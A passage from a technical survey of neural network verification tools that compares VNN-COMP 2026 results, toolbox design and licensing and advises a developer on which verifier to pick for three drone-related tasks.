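Ranking tools by solved instances instead of scores distorts the comparison in a different way, because safeNLP alone supplies 32 per cent of the instances in the regular track. For example, Bright solved more instances than NNV, but 937 of Bright's 2,048 were from safeNLP.

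### How much basic methods already solve

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, built SuperSimple as a baseline. It combines a gradient attack with the bounding library that α,β-CROWN uses, but does no branch and bound.

SuperSimple solved about half as many instances as α,β-CROWN. It did much better at finding counterexamples than at proving properties:

| Tool | Counterexamples found | Properties proved |
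|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 |
| SuperSimple's share of α,β-CROWN's total | 85% | 27% |

An ordinary attack finds most of the counterexamples that the best tool finds, so more elaborate methods help mainly with proving properties. SuperSimple proved no properties on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 139 respectively.

The baseline's results also show that two benchmarks no longer separate good tools from simple ones, so a high score on either is weak evidence that a tool has an advanced search method. SuperSimple solved 149 of the 150 instances in MalBeWare, a malware-classification benchmark, one more than Vibecheck. On the CORA image classifiers it solved 147, while the best tools solved 152.

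### Changes since 2025

The regular track grew from 16 benchmarks in 2025 to 24 in 2026, so the raw scores of the two years are not comparable. The table gives each returning tool's score as a percentage of the maximum.

| Tool | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 98% | 98% |
| NeuralSAT | 89% | 72% |
| PyRAT | 77% | 76% |
| CORA | 62% | 44% |
| NNV | 50% | 48% |
| nnenum | 46% | 20% |
| SobolBox | 37% | 19% |

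A tool's results can fall without the tool becoming worse. The reports for both years list the same version of NeuralSAT's code. If that is correct, NeuralSAT fell entirely because the benchmarks, the rules and the other entrants changed. In 2026, nnenum solved 841 safeNLP instances but scored only 2.9 on that benchmark because of 54 penalties.

Small changes to the rules can also change the ranking. Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 results twice, once requiring counterexamples to break the property exactly and once allowing an error of one millionth. NNV placed fifth and nnenum sixth under the exact rule, which the table uses, and they swapped places under the tolerance. The tolerance made more counterexamples valid, so more unsat answers counted as wrong. SobolBox's wrong answers rose from 55 to 437.

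### Whether verifiers complement one another

A single ranking can hide that a lower-placed tool solves problems the winner cannot. König tested for this in the comparison of eight older verifiers mentioned earlier. The study used 79 image classifiers from earlier research, 41 for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 38 for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and checked local robustness around 100 images for each. The main results use a distance of 0.012 and a one-hour limit per problem.

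One measure in the study is a tool's *marginal contribution*, the number of questions that only this tool solves. If $s(V)$ is the number that at least one tool in a group $V$ solves, the marginal contribution of tool $v$ is

$$s(V) - s(V \setminus \{v\}).$$

Marginal contribution can be misleading when tools overlap. If two tools solve the same 100 questions, each has a marginal contribution of zero, even though removing both would lose all 100. König therefore also uses the *Shapley value*, which averages a tool's contribution over every order in which the tools could join the group. In this example, each tool adds 100 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 50.

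The table covers the ReLU networks without max pooling, with 2,500 questions per dataset. "Only" means that no other tool on the same type of hardware solved the question.

| Verifier | Hardware | MNIST solved | Only | CIFAR-10 solved | Only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 16 | 841 | 31 |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 18 | 76 | 8 |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 20 | 400 | 0 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 26 | 915 | 119 |
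| BaB | CPU | 358 | 23 | 307 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 0 | 1,828 | 7 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 18 | 1,639 | 20 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 8 | 2,332 | 250 |

On the MNIST networks, every CPU tool solved some questions that the other four did not. α,β-CROWN solved the most questions of any tool and had the highest Shapley value of the three GPU tools, but at least one of the other two also solved every question it did. On CIFAR-10, it solved 504 fewer questions than BaDNB. Nearly all the questions the GPU tools solved there had counterexamples, so BaDNB's lead came mostly from finding counterexamples rather than from proofs.

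Running two tools side by side brought a modest gain. VeriNet and nnenum, with half an hour each, solved 1,817 MNIST questions, compared with 1,799 for VeriNet alone in an hour. Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963 CIFAR-10 questions, 48 more than Neurify alone. Some of the differences between tools arise because they cannot all load the same networks. Most of the MNIST questions that Neurify missed involved networks whose input format it does not accept.

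The 2026 competition results only partly fit this picture. PyRAT solved 42 more NN4Sys instances than NeuralSAT, while NeuralSAT solved 26 more on TinyImageNet, so those two tools complement each other. But α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks and left only 209 instances unsolved in total, so all the other tools together could add at most 6 per cent of the track's instances. In König's CIFAR-10 test, the other two GPU tools solved 536 questions that α,β-CROWN did not, or 21 per cent of the test.

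The difference may be partly because α,β-CROWN has improved. But the 2026 entrants also tuned their tools, while König deliberately used the default settings. A developer who runs α,β-CROWN on a new network without tuning it may therefore still benefit from trying a second tool.

### NNV3 and the MathWorks library

MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, sells its own verification library. The library did not take part in VNN-COMP in 2026, although MathWorks helped to fund the competition. Tumlin and colleagues, who develop NNV, compared the library's 2025 version with NNV3 on the same computer. The table shows how many properties each tool proved, found violated or left unresolved. NNV used approximate star sets in every row except the last, where it used a coarser variant.

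| Benchmark (instances) | MathWorks: proved / violated / unresolved | NNV3: proved / violated / unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu property 3 (20) | 0 / 3 / 17 | 10 / 3 / 7 |
| ACAS Xu property 4 (20) | 0 / 1 / 19 | 9 / 3 / 8 |
| RL (50) | 20 / 11 / 19 | 32 / 14 / 4 |
| OVAL21 (30) | 0 / 9 / 21 | 0 / 10 / 20 |
| Collins remaining life (62) | 10 / 47 / 5 | 10 / 47 / 5 |
| MNIST residual network (100) | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |

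NNV3 does far better than the library in the ACAS Xu rows, but those rows don't test the library's best method. That method is a fairly precise function based on DeepPoly, the linear-bound method described earlier, and it can only check whether a given label keeps the highest score. For the inequalities in ACAS Xu properties, the only documented option is a function that bounds each output by an interval, which loses the relation between the scores. The result is still a fair guide to what a user of the library can prove about ACAS Xu.

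On the residual network, the library could use its DeepPoly function, and both tools proved every property. For the smallest changes to the image, NNV3 took 6 seconds and the library took 10. For the largest changes, NNV3's time rose to 35 seconds, while the library still took 10. On OVAL21, NNV3 found one more counterexample than the library but averaged 33 seconds per instance, compared with the library's 0.3.

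In the Collins row, both tools report 47 violations among 62 instances, but at VNN-COMP 2026 NNV and six other tools found 17 violations and proved the remaining 45 properties. The instances may differ, since benchmark designers supply a program that can generate new ones, but Tumlin and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. An independent team would need to repeat the comparison before anyone relied on it to choose between the two tools.

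### What a ranking leaves out

VNN-COMP measures how well a tool performs when its developers have installed it, chosen its settings and seen the kind of network it will be tested on. A new user has none of these advantages. Ladner and colleagues suggest less tool tuning in future competitions, and Kaulen cites the difficulty of configuring leading verifiers as one reason for building SuperSimple. The score doesn't measure how long an engineer would need to get a first answer, or how helpful the error message is when a network fails to load.

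The competition also gives no credit for abilities outside its benchmarks. NNV can check fairness, uncertain weights, graph networks and video classifiers, but none of the 2026 benchmarks with a published description covers these, so they add nothing to its score. CORA's analysis of control loops doesn't count either. Marabou and ModelVerification.jl did not take part in 2026, so the results don't measure how well they perform.

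A developer choosing a tool for a particular network will learn more from testing the tools on that network than from the overall ranking. The organisers have published their evaluation platform, which runs tools in the competition's format on an ordinary server. It is meant for entrants to test their tools before submission, but a developer could adapt it to compare verifiers on the same network and properties.

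## Why one self-contained toolchain is hard to build

A developer with several kinds of network may find no single tool that suits them all. Wei and colleagues built ModelVerification.jl to solve this problem and presented it in 2024 as the first self-contained toolbox for many types of network and property. Shared file formats have since made it easier to switch between tools, but no toolbox yet covers everything a developer might want to verify.

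### The case for a single toolbox

Wei and colleagues describe a user who has to verify both a residual network and a neural ODE. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Each tool accepts only some networks. α,β-CROWN could handle the residual network but not the neural ODE, and NNV 2.0 could do the reverse.
2. Each tool has its own way of encoding properties.
3. α,β-CROWN uses Python and NNV uses MATLAB.
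4. The user therefore has to learn two toolboxes and two languages. Many users will find this too inconvenient and rely on ordinary testing instead.

The first premise still holds, but the example is out of date. NNV proved 93 properties of residual networks in the CIFAR-100 benchmark at VNN-COMP 2026, and its developers say it also handles neural ODEs. The example was already doubtful in 2024, because Wei and colleagues' own comparison table lists NNV 2.0 as supporting general computation graphs, which normally include residual connections. A vision transformer and a graph neural network would make a better example today, because none of the main toolboxes has proved properties of both in the tests covered earlier. α,β-CROWN has proved properties of vision transformers, and NNV of graph neural networks.

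The second premise is much weaker than it was. All 13 tools at VNN-COMP 2026 read ONNX networks and VNN-LIB properties, so a developer can write a robustness property once and try it in each tool. But the shared formats don't cover everything. In Wei and colleagues' neural ODE example, the user sets the time span in Julia code. A network may also need changes before any verifier accepts it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro et al., 2025) includes a diagram of current practice that shows the original network and a "verifier friendly" version separately.

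A tool's programming language matters less to someone who only wants to run it than to someone who has to add a layer type, track down a crash or call the verifier from another program. At VNN-COMP, for example, the organisers use each team's scripts to run MATLAB and Python tools in the same way. In *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents*, Daggitt (2025) reports that verifiers are difficult to connect to other reasoning tools, which has made deployment harder than expected. Platforms like CAISAR do some of this work, but the verifiers they call still have to be installed and kept up to date.

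### How ModelVerification.jl combines methods

ModelVerification.jl puts many verification methods into one Julia package. It is the successor to NeuralVerification.jl (2019), which implemented a range of methods and included a teaching example. Wei and colleagues say the older library's focus on teaching made it slow.

The new toolbox runs every method inside the same branch-and-bound loop. The user chooses three parts:

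- a **search method**, which decides which open case to examine next;
- a **split method**, which divides a case that the bounds cannot settle;
- a **propagation method**, which bounds the network's outputs for each case.

The earlier proof that $y \le 2.5$ in the small network shows how these methods work together. The propagation method, CROWN, gives an upper bound of 3 for the whole square, which is too loose. The split method then cuts the square in half at $x_1 = 0$. CROWN's bound is about 1.33 for the left half, which proves the property there, but about 2.67 for the right half, which is still too loose. Cutting the right half at $x_1 = 0.5$ gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, so the property holds for the whole square. Throughout, the search method keeps track of which pieces remain unproved.

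To use zonotopes instead of CROWN, the user changes only the propagation method. Julia makes this fairly simple through *multiple dispatch*, which lets several versions of a function share one name and selects one based on the types of all the arguments. The same call can therefore run one piece of code to send a zonotope through a convolution and another to send a star set through a ReLU, so the branch-and-bound loop doesn't need separate code for each combination.

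Wei and colleagues' example for a neural ODE has the same structure. The user loads a residual network that describes how the state changes, supplies a box of starting states and a box of safe final states, and selects the `ODETaylor` method with a time span of 1. The user then passes the search, split and propagation methods to `verify` as usual.

This design makes it easier to combine methods, but a developer who previously had to choose a toolbox now has to choose solvers and set their options. Wei and colleagues' table lists seven solvers, including α,β-CROWN, stars and zonotopes. In the example above, CROWN computes bounds for five regions. If the user had set a limit of three regions, the tool would have stopped without an answer, even though the property is true.

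### What the speed test supports

Wei and colleagues tested the toolbox's speed by checking ACAS Xu property 1 on all 45 networks. This property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow.

| Tool | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| ModelVerification.jl | 3.34 |
| α,β-CROWN | 8.37 |
| PyRAT | 9.12 |
| Marabou | 13.60 |

ModelVerification.jl was the fastest tool on most of the networks, but Wei and colleagues ran only their own tool and took the other times from the VNN-COMP 2023 results. They used a machine type from the competition but don't say whether the times include starting each program.

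Startup time could account for the whole difference between ModelVerification.jl and two of the other tools. At VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN took 5.6 seconds to start and PyRAT took 7.5. If the 2023 times included similar delays, α,β-CROWN would have taken about 2.8 seconds for verification and PyRAT about 1.6. Both are below ModelVerification.jl's 3.34 seconds, but that time may include some startup too, so the test does not show which tool verifies the property fastest.

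The test is also narrow. This property accounts for 45 of the 186 instances in the competition's ACAS Xu benchmark, and the networks have only five inputs, so the result is weak evidence about image classifiers. In the occlusion tests on residual networks described earlier, Wei and colleagues didn't compare ModelVerification.jl with other tools, and they report no results for a neural ODE. The speed test therefore shows that an interchangeable design can be fast enough on small networks, but not that ModelVerification.jl is faster than α,β-CROWN in general.

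### How comprehensive the toolbox is

The table compares the features that Wei and colleagues list for ModelVerification.jl with those that Tumlin and colleagues list for NNV3.

| Feature | ModelVerification.jl (2024) | NNV3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Network types | 4: fully connected, convolutional, residual, neural ODE | 8, including recurrent, graph and 3D convolutional |
| Layer types | 10 | 12 |
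| Activation functions | 3: ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | 6 |
| Set representations | 8 | 7 |

These counts are only a rough guide, because the two teams group features differently. For example, NNV3's list has no entry for residual networks, although the tool can verify them.

ModelVerification.jl covers verification methods more comprehensively than network types. It combines solvers that developers would otherwise find in several packages, and its input sets include the image blends described earlier. But it lists no recurrent, graph or transformer networks, and no properties that compare two networks. A developer who needs any of these still has to use another tool.

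Julia can also be an obstacle for Python developers. In their paper, Wei and colleagues describe a compiled library that Python users can call directly, but their documentation for the toolbox says the Python interface is still in development. The documentation refers to the 2023 competition benchmarks and includes a note to rewrite part of the installation guide "once project is done".

The toolbox did not take part in VNN-COMP 2026, so there are no recent independent results for it. Three of its developers helped design the competition's cersyve benchmark, so the group is still active in the field, but this doesn't show whether anyone still maintains the package. Before relying on it, a developer should check the dates of the latest code changes and try installing it with a current version of Julia.

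### NNV's route: extending one representation

NNV's developers have built their toolbox around star sets instead of many separate methods. Version 1.0 covered fully connected and convolutional networks, along with control loops. Version 2.0 added recurrent networks, neural ODEs and networks that label every pixel of an image. NNV3 added support for video, graphs and uncertain weights.

All the new representations follow the star-set definition given earlier. To support a new kind of data, a developer decides what the centre and generators contain, then writes rules for any new layers. For VolumeStar, the team extended the existing image code to handle an extra dimension. The code for sending a star through an affine layer stays the same.

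This approach took years, much of it spent combining existing code. Tumlin and colleagues explain that the main additions in NNV3 began as independent prototypes, each with its own interface and tests. The team had to give them a shared way to state properties and connect them to the same analysis code. NNV3 also runs automatic tests whenever the code changes, so new features are less likely to break old ones.

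Star sets extend well to affine operations, so they suited graphs and video. They are less suited to attention, which is not affine, and NNV3 still has no attention layer.

The same group has also started over in Python with a new toolbox, n2v. It still uses star sets but works directly with PyTorch, which many developers use to train their networks. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a way to make adoption easier. n2v doesn't need MATLAB and, unlike NNV3, can handle vision transformers.

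n2v, the rewrite of NNV, has not yet caught up with the original. In the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, n2v proved only 632 properties compared with NNV's 1,028, although it found more counterexamples (1,045 compared with 963). The competition report's description of n2v also doesn't mention neural ODEs, graphs or uncertain weights. For now, users have to choose between the newer interface and the wider range of features, and the group has to maintain two toolboxes.

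### Why the number of rules grows so quickly

A toolbox needs a rule for each combination of layer type and set representation that it supports. ModelVerification.jl lists ten layer types and eight set representations, which gives up to 80 combinations. Adding another layer type could require eight more rules, and adding another set representation could require ten.

The real number is lower because some combinations never occur and others can share code. For example, an identity layer returns any set unchanged. But each new rule still needs an argument that its result contains every possible output.

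Suppose a developer wants to add the absolute value, $|z|$, for an input between $-1$ and 3:

| Set representation | Rule for $\lvert z\rvert$ | Why it is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | The output lies in $[0, 3]$ | The input range includes 0, and 3 is the largest distance from 0 |
| Linear bounds | $\alpha z \le \lvert z\rvert \le 0.5z + 1.5$, with $\alpha$ between $-1$ and 1 | The upper line joins the ends of a graph that bends upwards, and the lower line never rises above the graph |
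| Zonotope | The output lies between $0.5z$ and $0.5z + 1.5$, with a new variable for the position | Both edges have the same slope and enclose the graph |
| Exact star | Copy the star, keep $z$ where $z \ge 0$, and use $-z$ where $z \le 0$ | The two copies cover every input |

A small mistake in one rule can make the tool unsound. If the developer calculated the interval from the two endpoints alone, the result would be $[1, 3]$. The tool would then wrongly prove that the output is always at least 1, although it is 0 when $z = 0$.

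The developer could avoid new rules by writing $|z|$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$. This reuses existing code but can loosen the bounds. Interval arithmetic then gives a range of 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 3, because it treats the two ReLUs as independent.

The tool also has to recognise the operation in the network file. According to LeCates and Wu, to add an operation to Luna, their C++ bounding library, a developer has to write code that reads the operation's shapes and settings from the ONNX file, then define its interval and linear bounds. If the engine is to optimise the slopes, the developer also has to define how. Luna's table of supported operations has ten rows, whereas ONNX has 193 operators. Daggitt (2026) puts the number of operator types in PyTorch at more than 3,500. A verifier doesn't need a rule for each of these because PyTorch converts them to ONNX operators on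 export, but a new release of PyTorch or ONNX can still produce a file that an older verifier can't read.

### Hardware and settings

A toolbox that combines many methods has to support both GPUs for bound propagation and CPUs for linear programming. The same layer may therefore need one version that processes arrays in batches and another that builds constraints for a solver. ModelVerification.jl supports both kinds of hardware, but Wei and colleagues say they still want to make the code better suited to GPUs, reduce its memory use and avoid repeated calculations.

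Even a fast method can perform badly with the wrong settings. α,β-CROWN has a separate version of its code for VNN-COMP, intended only for reproducing the competition results, so users of the main version cannot assume it will match those results on their own networks. Kaulen and Hoos have published work on choosing α,β-CROWN's settings automatically, which suggests that good ones are hard to find by hand.

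NeuralSAT avoids this problem by using one setup for all benchmarks, and it still finished fourth at VNN-COMP 2026. However, it received 94 penalties, so a developer would have to check its answers carefully.

### Licences and maintenance

Licences make it harder to put the best methods into one free package. The table shows what Ladner and colleagues report for the 2026 entrants.

| External requirement | Tools |
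|---|---|
| MATLAB licence | NNV, CORA |
| Gurobi licence | α,β-CROWN (for some benchmarks), Vibecheck, NeuralSAT, Bright |
| Optional Gurobi licence | ACT, nnenum |
| Licence from CEA for closed-source code | PyRAT |
| None listed | n2v, SuperSimple, SobolBox, Agate |

n2v was the highest-placed tool with no such requirement, in eighth place. A company that wanted to combine the strengths of α,β-CROWN, NNV and PyRAT might need three licences. It also could not rely on PyRAT's free licence, which is only for academic research, and it could not inspect PyRAT's code.

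A more radical solution is to write every solver from scratch, as in alabsystems' *ny*, a verifier written in Rust that uses no outside solver to reach its verdicts. It reads ONNX, PyTorch and several other model formats, bounds its own rounding errors, and reruns each counterexample before reporting it. Its self-containment is stricter than ModelVerification.jl's because it concerns the code behind each answer, not the range of networks. But *ny* is early research software and did not take part in VNN-COMP 2026, so there is no independent evidence of how well it works.

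Many of the tools come from universities, and development can stop when a project ends or its main developer moves on. Wei and colleagues note that some older toolboxes are no longer maintained. DNNF, a tool for finding counterexamples, was last updated in August 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of software repositories. Its developer, David Shriver, entered a new tool, Agate, at VNN-COMP 2026 without an institutional affiliation. Agate converts a network and property into one model using a method similar to DNNF's, but its other parts are new and unfinished. In contrast, NNV was updated in January 2026, according to the same index, and released version 3 later that year.

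Rewriting a tool from scratch lets developers choose a better language or drop old code, but users may lose features they depend on. It can also bring back problems that were already fixed in the old tool.

### Why Luna rewrites an existing method

LeCates and Wu wrote Luna so that tools in C++ or MATLAB could use α-CROWN without starting Python. Wu also worked on Marabou, which is mainly in C++. Luna can run on its own or as a component in another program, so developers could use its bounds in a verifier without implementing α-CROWN themselves.

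The rewrite required more than translating a published algorithm. LeCates and Wu point out that papers on α-CROWN leave the programmer many decisions that affect speed and the quality of the bounds.

One difficulty is choosing the order in which the backward pass visits layers when a network has several paths. In a residual network, one layer's output goes both to the next layer and to a later addition. The engine has to combine the contributions from both paths before it continues towards the input. Luna counts how many contributions each layer has yet to receive and processes the layer when the count reaches zero.

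Another difficulty concerns constants. Suppose the engine has an upper bound of $a + b - 1$, where $a$ and $b$ come from two paths that later meet. If it carries the $-1$ along both paths, the final bound will include $-2$ and be too low, so the tool could prove a false property. Luna avoids this by sending the constant along only one path.

Luna also gives developers a way to check existing tools, though writing a second implementation takes time. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple all use the Python library auto_LiRPA, so a bug in it could give all three the same wrong answer. Agreement between one of them and a tool that uses Luna would be stronger evidence that an answer is correct than agreement among the three.

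### Vibecheck and cheaper code

Writing a powerful verifier may no longer take years. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created one, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, mostly using Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software created largely by instructing an AI model instead of writing the code by hand.

The tool combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programs. It also optimises the slopes of its linear bounds, as α-CROWN does, and has a new branch-and-bound solver for GPUs. This mix of methods is close to what ModelVerification.jl aimed to offer, though the tool's developers do not mention neural ODEs or control loops in their description.

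At VNN-COMP 2026, Vibecheck finished second and received no penalties in the regular track. nnenum, an older tool that Bak and Wehbe also entered, received 58. The comparison is weak evidence about AI-written code in general, because the tools use different methods. Bak also had years of experience with verifiers, and the developers could test their work on public benchmarks. Someone without that background might not have noticed when the AI model produced a faulty bound.

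A clean competition record is evidence that a verifier is sound, but it can't prove it. Vibecheck returned unsat for 1,947 regular instances, with no known errors. This would show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 650 such answers are wrong if the instances were a random sample and the organisers could detect every error. But the instances come from 24 benchmarks with many similar questions, and the organisers can usually detect a false unsat only if another tool finds a counterexample. SAT ReLU is more informative because its designer knew all the answers in advance, and Vibecheck got all 100 right. However, its networks are simple and don't test Vibecheck's rules for transformers.

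An AI model could quickly write rules for all 80 combinations of layer and set representation, but someone would still have to establish that they are sound. If each rule independently had a 99 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that all 80 were correct would be only 45 per cent. For a simple classifier that used four of the rules, the chance that all four were correct would be 96 per cent. A broad toolbox is therefore harder to trust as a whole than when it is used on one familiar kind of network.

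Developers can also use AI-written code to make verifiers easier to trust. A model could write more tests, build a second version of a bounding engine, or add code that records a proof of each unsat answer. Proofs are the most promising of these, for the reasons given earlier. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues present a checker for Marabou's proofs and prove that the checker is sound. If Vibecheck could produce proofs in a suitable format, a similar checker could catch mistakes in its search, whether a person or an AI model had written the code.

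Someone would still need to review the code that reads the network and property, but that is a much smaller job than reviewing a complete verifier.

### Choosing tools for three tasks

Suppose a developer at a drone company has three tasks:

- prove that a residual image classifier keeps its label when every pixel changes by up to 1/255;
- prove that a neural ODE with three state variables never predicts a battery temperature above 60 degrees after one minute;
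- prove that a compressed copy of a small controller stays within 0.1 of the original.

For the classifier, α,β-CROWN is the best starting point. It proved 127 CIFAR-100 properties at VNN-COMP 2026, compared with NNV's 93. The developer should start with a few dozen images and the defaults, then adjust the settings if too many runs time out.

The right tool for the neural ODE depends on how the drone's software solves the equation. If it always takes 20 steps of equal length, the developer can export those steps as one residual network and use α,β-CROWN again, provided it supports all the operations. A solver that changes its step size according to the state is harder to export, so NNV is a better choice in that case. Its developers have published a method for neural ODEs and still maintain the tool. ModelVerification.jl is an alternative that doesn't need a MATLAB licence, but it has no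 published results for this type of network. Either tool would bound the exact solution of the equation, so the developer also has to allow for the solver's error. If the error is at most 0.1 degrees, the limit to prove is 59.9 degrees.

For the compressed controller, the developer can write one VNN-LIB 2.0 query that names both networks and declares that they have the same structure. α,β-CROWN is again the natural choice because it settled all 50 instances of isomorphic_acasxu, the competition benchmark that seems closest to this task, while NNV settled none.

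So α,β-CROWN may be enough for all three tasks, and the developer needs NNV only if the neural ODE uses variable steps. With NNV alone, the developer would probably get fewer proofs for the classifier and no answer for the compressed controller.

For the most important unsat answers, the developer should run a second tool that doesn't rely on auto_LiRPA. n2v is free and can check the classifier, but it has no published results on comparing two networks. Vibecheck settled 38 of the 50 isomorphic_acasxu instances, so it is a better second check for the controller if the company has a Gurobi licence. If the second tool returns sat, the developer can run its counterexample in the drone's software to see whether the violation is real.
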